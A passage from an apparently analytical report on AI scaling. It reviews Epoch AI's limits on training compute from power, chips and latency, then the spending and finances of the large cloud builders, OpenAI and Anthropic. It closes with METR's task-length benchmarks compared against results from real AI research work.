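The last constraint, which Epoch calls the latency wall, comes from steps that have to happen in order. Each batch of training data has to pass forward and back through all of a language model's layers before the next batch can start, and the chips have to share partial results at each layer. Adding chips divides the calculation into smaller pieces but doesn't remove the waiting between steps.

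For example, a model with about 800 layers and a minimum delay of 120 microseconds per layer, counting both directions, takes about a tenth of a second to process each batch. It can process about 240 million batches in nine months, or about 1.4 × 10^16 tokens at 60 million tokens per batch. By the formula for data, this allows a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Communication is slower between servers than within them, and with a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, Epoch's ceiling fell to 7 × 10^30 FLOP, which is still 35 times the target.

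Larger batches would reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns from each step. Epoch's final range assumes that the useful batch size grows with the model, which it calls speculative. This assumption matters little for a run in 2030, because fixing batches at 60 million tokens would lower the bottom of the range from 3 × 10^30 to 2 × 10^30.

### How the forecast looks two years later

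Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, again found that training compute could keep growing four to five times a year. By 2030, the largest models would use about 10^29 FLOP, half the earlier figure, but the largest training runs would need about 10 gigawatts instead of 6.

Much of that difference probably arises because the 2024 calculation assumed training runs would become three times longer. A year later, Epoch thought that frontier runs had settled at around two months, since a company that trains for too long risks losing to a rival that starts later with better methods and chips. If runs don't get longer, the 2024 calculation gives about 17 gigawatts for 2 × 10^29 FLOP, or 8 gigawatts for 10^29.

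Power is therefore a tighter limit than it seemed in 2024. Epoch acknowledged that training runs beyond the low gigawatts might be impossible to organise by 2030, but it expected companies to manage by using several sites, solar power with batteries, or off-grid gas generators. In 2025, as part of Epoch's work with EPRI, Josh You and David Owen forecast that total AI power use would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. Power for the largest runs had been growing by a factor of 2.1 each year. Both rates can continue for a while only if the largest runs take a growing share of the total.

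So far, builders have often found ways to work around limits on grid power. xAI ran its Colossus site partly on mobile generators because the local grid couldn't supply enough power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, much faster than a transmission line can be built. It also finds that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

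Total power use has probably grown faster than the 2024 study expected. The study's central case implied about 6.5 gigawatts for AI in North America by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate that the AI chips sold worldwide by then needed over 10 gigawatts. The comparison is only approximate because the second figure is global.

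Epoch was right about which parts would hold back chip production. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* names advanced packaging and HBM, and not the processors, as the bottlenecks of 2025. Part of the earlier growth in HBM had come from converting production lines for ordinary memory, which can't go on indefinitely. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

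Production has kept growing despite these shortages. Sales of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and have since grown 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. In figures from November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the Google-designed chips shipped by Broadcom doubled in a single quarter.

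Epoch estimates that the industry had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. In its 2024 study, Epoch estimated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would require 100 million. If the total sold grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass that number in the autumn of 2027. Chips now look less likely than power to prevent such a run by 2030.

### Single sites and the demand for inference

The record for computing power at one site has grown even faster than chip sales, by about 3.3 times a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI based this estimate on only ten record-holders. When it varied the data to reflect their uncertainty, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses an older Epoch dataset, found that the computing power of leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. The pace may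 have picked up since then, but the evidence is too noisy to be sure.

Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is the largest site, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If one company used all of it for six months at 40% of top speed, as Epoch assumed in 2024, the training run would reach about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. That is already within the range the study considered possible on a single campus by 2030. Epoch doesn't expect any site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. It then expects the largest sites to return to the trend, with Meta's Hyperion at 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

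However, companies don't have to use a whole site for one training run. Epoch lists three companies as users of Colossus 2, and all of them have customers to serve. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a newsletter post that Epoch AI published as the writers' own views, Emberson and Sevilla found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. By November, Epoch AI had estimated that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks, had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Raw computing power had grown only 2.6-fold, so the industry was getting more inference out of each unit of compute. That eases the shortage, but serving customers still competes with training for the same chips.

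The 2024 study may have overestimated the share of its computing capacity that a company could put into training. It assumed up to 80% at the start of a large run. In 2025, Epoch AI reported that the companies it had data on had been using 60–80% of their compute for inference. If the best-supplied company could spare only 20–40% for one run, the 8 gigawatts in the power calculation would fall to 2–4 gigawatts.

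Epoch still expects training and inference to grow together, because a better-trained model needs less inference to do equally good work. In its example, a company spends 100 units of compute on inference and 1 on training. If ten times more training cuts the inference needed to a tenth, the company can get the same results with 10 units of each, for a total of 20 instead of 101. The argument is reasonable for a company planning a year ahead, but less so for one that can't serve all its paying customers this month.

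### How fast the largest run has to grow

Suppose the largest run of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times more than the largest of 2024. Reaching 2 × 10^29 by 2030 takes a further 400-fold increase, or about 3.3-fold a year for five years. Other rates give these results:

| Growth per year | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.9 × 10^28 |
| 2.9-fold | 1.0 × 10^29 |
| 3.3-fold | 2.0 × 10^29 |
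| 4-fold | 5.1 × 10^29 |

Epoch's 2025 report describes 10^29 FLOP as 1,000 times the compute of that year's leading models, which puts those models near 10^26 FLOP. From that starting point, compute would have to grow about 4.6-fold a year to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030.

If the largest training run grew only as fast as chip sales have since 2024, it would reach a quarter of the target in 2030 and the full target about a year and a half later. Slower growth of this kind would delay very large runs without ruling them out, so it would be a mistake to plan for a plateau just because the 2030 forecast had failed.

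Training runs and chip capacity can grow at different rates for years. Even the total stock of chips doesn't grow at the same rate as new sales. If companies buy 10 units of computing power in one year, 25 in the next and 62.5 in the third, sales grow 2.5-fold each year, but the stock goes from 10 to 35 to 97.5, growing 3.5-fold and then 2.8-fold. The stock's growth settles near 2.5-fold a year only later. The size of the largest run also depends on what share of the stock one company owns, how much of that share it gives to a single run, and for how long.

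According to Epoch AI, a frontier training run in 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it lasted. The largest run could therefore grow faster than installed computing power for some time, but not indefinitely. Epoch projected that installed computing power would grow 2.3-fold a year and the largest run 4- to 5-fold. If runs stay the same length and use chips equally well, fourfold annual growth would raise the largest run's share to 40% by 2030, and fivefold growth would raise it above 100%. The upper end of Epoch's forecast therefore requires longer runs, more efficient training or faster growth in chip supply.

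A similar limit applies to the companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their share rose from 25% to 100% over five years, while the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, their combined compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year. That matches the rate needed for 2 × 10^29, but it would leave no compute for Google, Meta or anyone else. One of the three companies could instead put more of its own compute into a single run. Epoch AI concludes that continued scaling beyond that would require the whole buildout to speed up. It says this would take dramatic economic changes, since the industry already spends close to $1 trillion a year.

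No confirmed public figures show how much compute went into the closed frontier models of 2026. Outsiders can count buildings in satellite images and estimate chip sales from company accounts, but they can't work out the size of a training run from either. We therefore don't know whether the largest run has kept up with the 3.3-fold pace since 2025. This missing data also makes it harder to apply laws that depend on training compute.

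### Feasible growth and actual growth

Epoch's work is good evidence against the claim that physical or supply limits must stop scaling before 2030. Its estimate has held up against two years of new data, although some of the assumptions behind it have not. Power was the constraint Epoch worried about most, and it is still the most likely to keep the largest runs below 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

Epoch estimated that the hardware for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. It did not study whether anyone would make that investment.

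We also can't infer from the four ceilings what the resulting model could do. Epoch suggested that progress by 2030 might be as drastic as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, because the increase in compute would be the same. But on the corrected Hoffmann fit, a second 10,000-fold increase in compute lowers the loss only about a fifth as much as the first. The second increase might still bring new abilities that are as important or more so, but an estimate of power and chip supply gives no reason to expect that.

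The study also weakens the claim that nobody could stop scaling. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need gigawatts of power and millions of chips, which companies would have to order years ahead. TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the critical components. A government that wanted to limit the largest runs could inspect the large data centers and regulate the few suppliers. Better algorithms would be harder to control because they can spread through published papers.

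## Whether the money for scaling will last

Epoch's study left open whether anyone would pay for a training run whose hardware costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Companies now spend on that scale every year. By the Financial Times's count, the four largest builders of data centres (Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta) spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. These companies and the investors who fund OpenAI and Anthropic expect to earn the money back from customers. If they stop expecting that, scaling could slow even with plenty of chips and electricity.

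### What the builders spend and how they pay for it

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the four companies' capital spending plans each quarter. *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* (Finance.ua, relaying the Financial Times) reports their free cash flow, which is the cash from operations left after capital spending.

| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October | Free cash flow, July–September |
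|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Microsoft cut its plan, which had stood at $175 billion in July, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it was short of money.

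In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies could easily fund their investments from their operations, which brought in $401.7 billion while they invested $257.4 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. In the same months of 2026, they brought in $498 billion and invested $496.7 billion. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet now plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta is looking to raise $95 billion. The four companies and Oracle also sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

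The big cloud companies intend to spend more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion, which would be about $163 billion more than the companies could cover from their own cash.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Press reports about AI companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. OpenAI accounted for over $40 billion of the August total. The other $65 billion was Anthropic's, a figure taken from press reports before the company had published any accounts.

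OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or about $2.60 spent for every dollar earned. Nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes them as audited figures that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*, gives a second-hand figure of $750 billion for OpenAI's compute plans.

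Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's revenue and compute spending have both been tripling each year. When costs exceed revenue and both triple, the loss triples too. OpenAI therefore has to make revenue grow faster than costs or find more outside money every year.

Anthropic's finances are much clearer because it had to publish them before selling shares. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports unaudited third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports that this was 47% more than in the second quarter, when revenue had grown 144% from the first.

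This slowdown has at least two possible causes. Anthropic says customers want more than its computing capacity can supply. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company also lost ground to OpenAI because users disliked several of its models. Neither cause would mean that demand for AI as a whole had weakened.

Josh You puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This agrees with the $9.9 billion in the company's filing. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* calculates that this was 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. Part of the increase came from short-term capacity, which Anthropic bought at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term contracts.

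Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at most 27% of Anthropic's first-half compute bill went on serving paying users, and at least two-thirds on training, research and internal use. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion and brought in $16.3 billion, so Anthropic makes plenty of money on its existing models and spends much of that on developing new ones.

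Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. But the loss includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* explains. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss for nine months was $104 billion, mostly because Anthropic had borrowed through notes that investors can swap for shares. As its valuation rose, those notes became more valuable to their holders, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss.

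### Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83, above the $70–78 it had first proposed, and raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* confirms that this beat the previous record, the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows.

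Even so, the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue. Investors had been discussing a valuation of $2 trillion in early October.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that by the start of November Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that a later version of the IPO filing raised the total to $900.9 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030. Anthropic expects to pay another $150–175 billion under deals that don't fix an amount.

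### How revenue pays for the next round of compute

Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess what customers will want by then. It then signs contracts, many of them lasting for years, with cloud companies and chip makers. The suppliers can show these contracts to their shareholders and lenders as evidence of demand, which helps them raise the money to build. When the capacity becomes available, Anthropic uses some of it to serve customers and most of it to develop new models. If the new models sell, revenue rises and Anthropic can place a bigger order next time.

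The orders therefore depend more on expected revenue than on current revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year.

Investors cover the difference, and some of them are also suppliers. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering, and several will get some of that money back as payment for chips or cloud services. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. If Anthropic got into trouble, they could lose a large customer just as their investment lost value.

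But the companies also earn money from outside customers. In one year, the number of organisations paying Anthropic $100,000 or more annually rose from under 1,000 to almost 12,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Some revenue is less secure. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint thinks these probably include rival laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers.

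### Where the loop could break

Anthropic's bills are mostly fixed, but its revenue could fall, since customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. According to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, an earlier version of Anthropic's compute commitments totaled $518 billion, about 80% of which was payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

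If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until the end of 2030, Anthropic would have roughly $430 billion to meet about $450 billion of commitments. This rough calculation starts with the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic had at the end of September, plus about $105 billion from the share sales. It then adds about $290 billion in further revenue and subtracts about $95 billion in costs other than compute, leaving out the donation charge. A stall in revenue would be painful but would take years to bankrupt the company. It would end the growth in new orders much sooner, because Anthropic would already have more capacity on the way than it could pay for.

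Falling prices could cause such a stall. Anthropic says its September model, Opus 5.5, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency. If customers pay 40% less per task, they must run 67% more tasks to keep revenue the same. So far, their use has grown much faster than that. If usage levels off while competition keeps pushing prices down, even an excellent model could bring in less revenue than the one before it.

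AI adoption is still shallow. An opinion article in The National cites the Stanford AI Index, in which 88% of surveyed organisations used AI somewhere, but the share using agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) remained in single digits for almost every business function. It also cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which estimated that workers used generative AI in 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. These figures can support either side of the argument over whether the money will last. Adoption has a lot of room to grow, but companies may take years to reorganise their work, and the bills for data centres will come due sooner. The figures also predate most of the revenue growth of 2026.

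Investors may lose patience before customers do. The four builders lost about $900 billion of market value in a day after their third-quarter results, with Alphabet down 13%. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* links the wider fall in technology shares to doubts about quick returns and to higher borrowing costs. If Anthropic borrows, it may have to pay higher interest than most borrowers, because Blackstone expects rating agencies to put Anthropic's debt just below investment grade. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so other shareholders can't vote to change its plans. But they can sell their shares, which makes it harder for the company to raise money again.

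### How long spending could grow this fast

After first-quarter results, the four builders planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. The table shows what happens if that growth repeats every year or if it slows to 40%, about the rate needed to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

| Year | Spending at 77% growth | Spending at 40% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
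| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $1.0 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | $2.8 trillion |

World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to World Bank figures that Mint cites. Spending of $7.1 trillion by only four companies would be 6% of that, compared with 0.6% in 2026. By 2035, the same growth rate would take their spending above 2025's world output, so the growth rate has to fall long before then.

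The limit probably comes sooner, because somebody has to earn the money back. Mint reports that the research firm IDC expects AI to have a total economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, an estimate Anthropic considers too low. If their spending grew 77% a year, the four builders would spend $28 trillion between 2026 and 2031, more than the entire impact IDC expects. At 40% a year, they would spend about $12 trillion, more than half of that impact.

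Compute would keep growing even if spending grew more slowly. Capital spending has risen about 1.7-fold a year since 2024, while the computing power of the chips sold has risen 2.5-fold, so each dollar seems to buy about 1.5 times as much computing power every year. This estimate is rough because capital spending also pays for buildings. If spending grew 40% a year and this improvement continued, the computing power sold would still double annually. But a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030 requires 3.3-fold yearly growth, so companies would fall well short of it unless they put a larger share of their chips into a single run.

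### The bubble argument

The economist Robin Hanson argued on his blog Overcoming Bias in November 2026 that AI revenue has plateaued far below the level that would justify current spending, which raises fears of a crash. He thinks AI is improving mainly at maths and programming and has gained little ground in most other jobs. He compares AI to a country that trains its people mainly in maths and tries to live by selling maths consulting. However good the consultants were, the world wouldn't buy enough of their work to make the country rich.

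Even in programming, he says, employers aren't spending noticeably more on workers in total, through more jobs or higher pay, as they should be if AI made programmers much more productive. One reader replied that most companies adopted AI agents too recently to have gone through a full yearly round of reviews and hiring plans. That is a fair objection to drawing conclusions from 2026 wage data, but it doesn't show that spending will rise later.

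Revenue has not plateaued, contrary to Hanson's claim. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.5-fold in about eight months, and Anthropic grew 47% even in its disappointing third quarter. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* concludes that the case for a bubble is weaker than a year ago, largely because revenue has grown faster than investment. It also concedes that the other main argument against a bubble no longer holds, since not all of the biggest technology companies can still pay for their investments out of profits.

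Comparing growth rates also makes the position look safer than it is. The two laboratories added $75 billion to their run rate by August, while the builders planned to spend over $300 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. But the builders don't need to recover that spending in one year. About 65% of Alphabet's recent technical investment went on servers and networking equipment, which generally lasts six years, and the rest on data centres, which last from seven to 40. If the other three companies divide their spending similarly, and an average data centre lasts 20 years, the 2026 purchases will depreciate by about $90 billion a year. Including purchases from 2025 and $1 trillion of purchases in 2027 brings the total to about $270 billion a year, not counting electricity, staff or any profit.

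Cloud sales are growing by roughly that much. Google's more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion a quarter, and Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion. At an annual rate, their combined sales were about $114 billion higher than a year earlier. Some of that money came from AI laboratories that rely on investors, and some had nothing to do with AI, so not all of it can count towards paying for the chips. The investment could still pay off if sales keep growing like this for a few more years. If they level off near their present size, Hanson will have been right about the spending.

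### What a crash would stop, and what it would leave

A crash would quickly stop new orders. Builders would cancel projects they hadn't started, and a laboratory that depended on outside money might have to give up its largest training runs. Existing chips would keep working. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power after several years in which sales grew 2.5-fold a year. About 60 of those units would be less than a year old. If sales then halved and stayed there, the world would still add 30 units in each of the next two years, minus whatever wore out.

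Prices for renting chips would probably fall, because bankrupt companies' equipment would go to new owners who had paid less for it. Anyone who still had money could then afford a larger training run than before. Microsoft, which still has positive cash flow, might be able to do this, and so might a government. The opportunity would be shorter than the one after the broadband boom of the 1990s, because AI servers last about six years, while the unused cables stayed usable for decades.

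Researchers would also keep what they had learned. Algorithmic efficiency has been growing two- to sixfold a year, so a developer using the same chips could still improve its models considerably. Progress would slow, because finding better methods takes experiments, which need compute and well-paid staff. But capability could keep improving for years after spending levelled off.

A funding crash would not undo existing risks either. Developers have already published the parameters of many capable models, though these trail the best closed ones. Anyone who has downloaded them could keep using them even if the companies that made them went bankrupt.

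## Task-length benchmarks against AI's results in real research work

Many forecasters rely on time horizons, which rate a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. The best-known figures come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group. It estimates that in 2023 the best models could complete four-minute software tasks half the time, and that by early 2026 they could do the same with tasks of at least 16 hours.

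Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argued in November 2026 that such figures badly mislead people about real work. He calculated from company data that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Comparing a 50% success rate with an 80% one accounts for less than half of the contrast with the benchmark figures.

### How METR measures a time horizon

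METR first times skilled people on its collection of software and research-engineering tasks, which a program can grade. Where reliable times are missing, METR uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR works out how often each model succeeds on each one. To turn these rates into a single number, it fits a logistic curve, as Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*. The curve falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones, and can be written as:

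p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. A model with an h of 16 hours and a k of 1 has a 20% chance of success on a 64-hour task and an 80% chance on a four-hour task, so its 80% horizon is four hours.

A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work unsupervised for 16 hours, because agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

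In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that the chart doesn't show reliability at 95% or 99%. If the curve above held that far, the same model's horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95% and ten minutes at 99%. An employer who can't easily check the work needs a high success rate, but a hacker who can try again may not, since three independent attempts at 50% give an 88% chance of at least one success.

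### Twelve hours, or anything from five to 66

These are METR's estimates at 50% success, as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and Marcus report them, with the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
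| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The last two are very uncertain. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, and METR's 95% confidence interval for it runs from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the collection has few very long tasks, and that the times humans need for them are more often guesses. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

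The growth rate is uncertain too. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. They have grown faster since 2024, but how much faster depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the growth rate from tenfold a year to 17-fold. METR thinks the trend changed slightly because the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. If exchanging some software tasks for others can change the trend this much, there is no strong reason to expect the same trend in other kinds of work.

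Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In mid-January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam accepts that METR's figures may be right for METR's tasks. He objects to using them to predict how soon AI will automate AI research, now that two companies have published results from that work itself. In an earlier piece, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he argued against expecting a rapid takeoff (Naam, 2026).

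For his comparison, he estimates the benchmark horizon of each company's newest model from its ECI score, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles about every five points. His estimates are 33 times the real-work figure for OpenAI and 41 times the figure for Google, which implies benchmark horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google.

So Naam is comparing company data with an extrapolation, and some of the gap could come from the rule of thumb. But the gap is large even without the rule of thumb. The longest 80% horizon METR has measured is about four hours, for Mythos Preview, by Naam's account. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google, and newer models would probably do at least as well on METR's tasks.

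Naam also adjusted OpenAI's success rates upwards because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests, and the agents' tools sometimes fail. Without this adjustment, the horizon would be shorter than 16 minutes.

### What the companies counted as success

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, was the first of the company's two reports on how its researchers use coding agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and grouped tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a human. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It didn't explain how it sampled the tasks.

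In those data, a person stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, whereas METR's agents get no such help.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), from 18 November, estimates how often agents succeed by themselves:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

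OpenAI had changed its method by then, so we can't simply join the two sets of results into one trend.

Agents' success rates varied widely by kind of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of requests to build environments for training and testing models and 25% of requests involving code that runs and serves finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* uses broader categories, with success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Some kinds of work may involve longer tasks, so these figures don't separate the effect of task length from the effect of the kind of work.

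Naam's similar chart for Google covers only one period, so it shows a level but no trend. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), a safety report from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it did find that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Differences in how fast people work could account for much of the gap. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. A task that takes METR's tester 160 minutes might then take an OpenAI researcher 16. Correcting for a tenfold difference would cut the 33-fold gap to about threefold and the 41-fold gap to about fourfold.

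That correction makes sense if OpenAI was estimating how long an expert who already knows the code would take, but its September post mentions only the time "a human" would take. If OpenAI meant an ordinary programmer, it and METR are already using similar units and the whole gap remains. Witkin criticises METR's human testers as a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers, so METR's own unit isn't firmly established either.

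METR's tasks are also cleaner than real work, and Witkin quotes METR's own list of the differences. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements. The tasks don't involve other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. Lee points out that in an office, goals may change halfway through and colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well.

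In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held it to the standards they would apply to a person. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A report that meets two-thirds of the criteria may be unusable, so this figure isn't the share of tasks completed. The result supports the view that messy work is harder for AI, but it doesn't measure how much messiness shortens a time horizon.

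Some real requests are impossible as written, and these reduce an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. Suppose one request in ten is impossible, whatever its length, and k is 1. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the possible ones. The impossible requests therefore halve its 80% horizon but reduce its 50% horizon by a fifth. Naam tried to correct for such requests, but a small error in the correction can change the 80% horizon a lot.

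Researchers also choose which tasks to give the agents. If they do the easy work themselves, or hand over harder problems as models improve, the success rate will understate progress. OpenAI found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often, but we can't assume that the overall mix became harder. Between January and August, OpenAI also saw notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates above. If monitoring rose from 10% to 30% of requests and displaced code for serving models, overall success would rise by about 11 percentage points without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warned in November that changes in delegation may explain part of the increase since March.

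Finally, the benchmark may exaggerate progress. Hong and colleagues note that developers sometimes train models for a benchmark. Models would then improve faster on tasks like METR's than on work that is hard to score automatically. Unlike a fixed difference in human speed, this would widen the gap over time.

METR and the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario had raised several of these problems before Naam did. In January 2026, METR published a note by its researcher Thomas Kwa on the limits of time horizons and common misreadings of them. Naam credits METR with recognising the difference between expert and ordinary programmers, and the forecasters with warning that real-world times might be much shorter. These earlier statements answer the charge that the researchers mistook a benchmark for real work, but not Naam's claim that the gap is growing.

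### A wrong level or a wrong growth rate

If real-work horizons are always 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons, they still double equally fast. Progress simply arrives later. Making up a 33-fold gap takes about five doublings:

| Doubling time | Delay from a 33-fold gap | Delay from a 41-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 15 months | 16 months |
| 109 days | 18 months | 19 months |
| 7 months | 35 months | 38 months |

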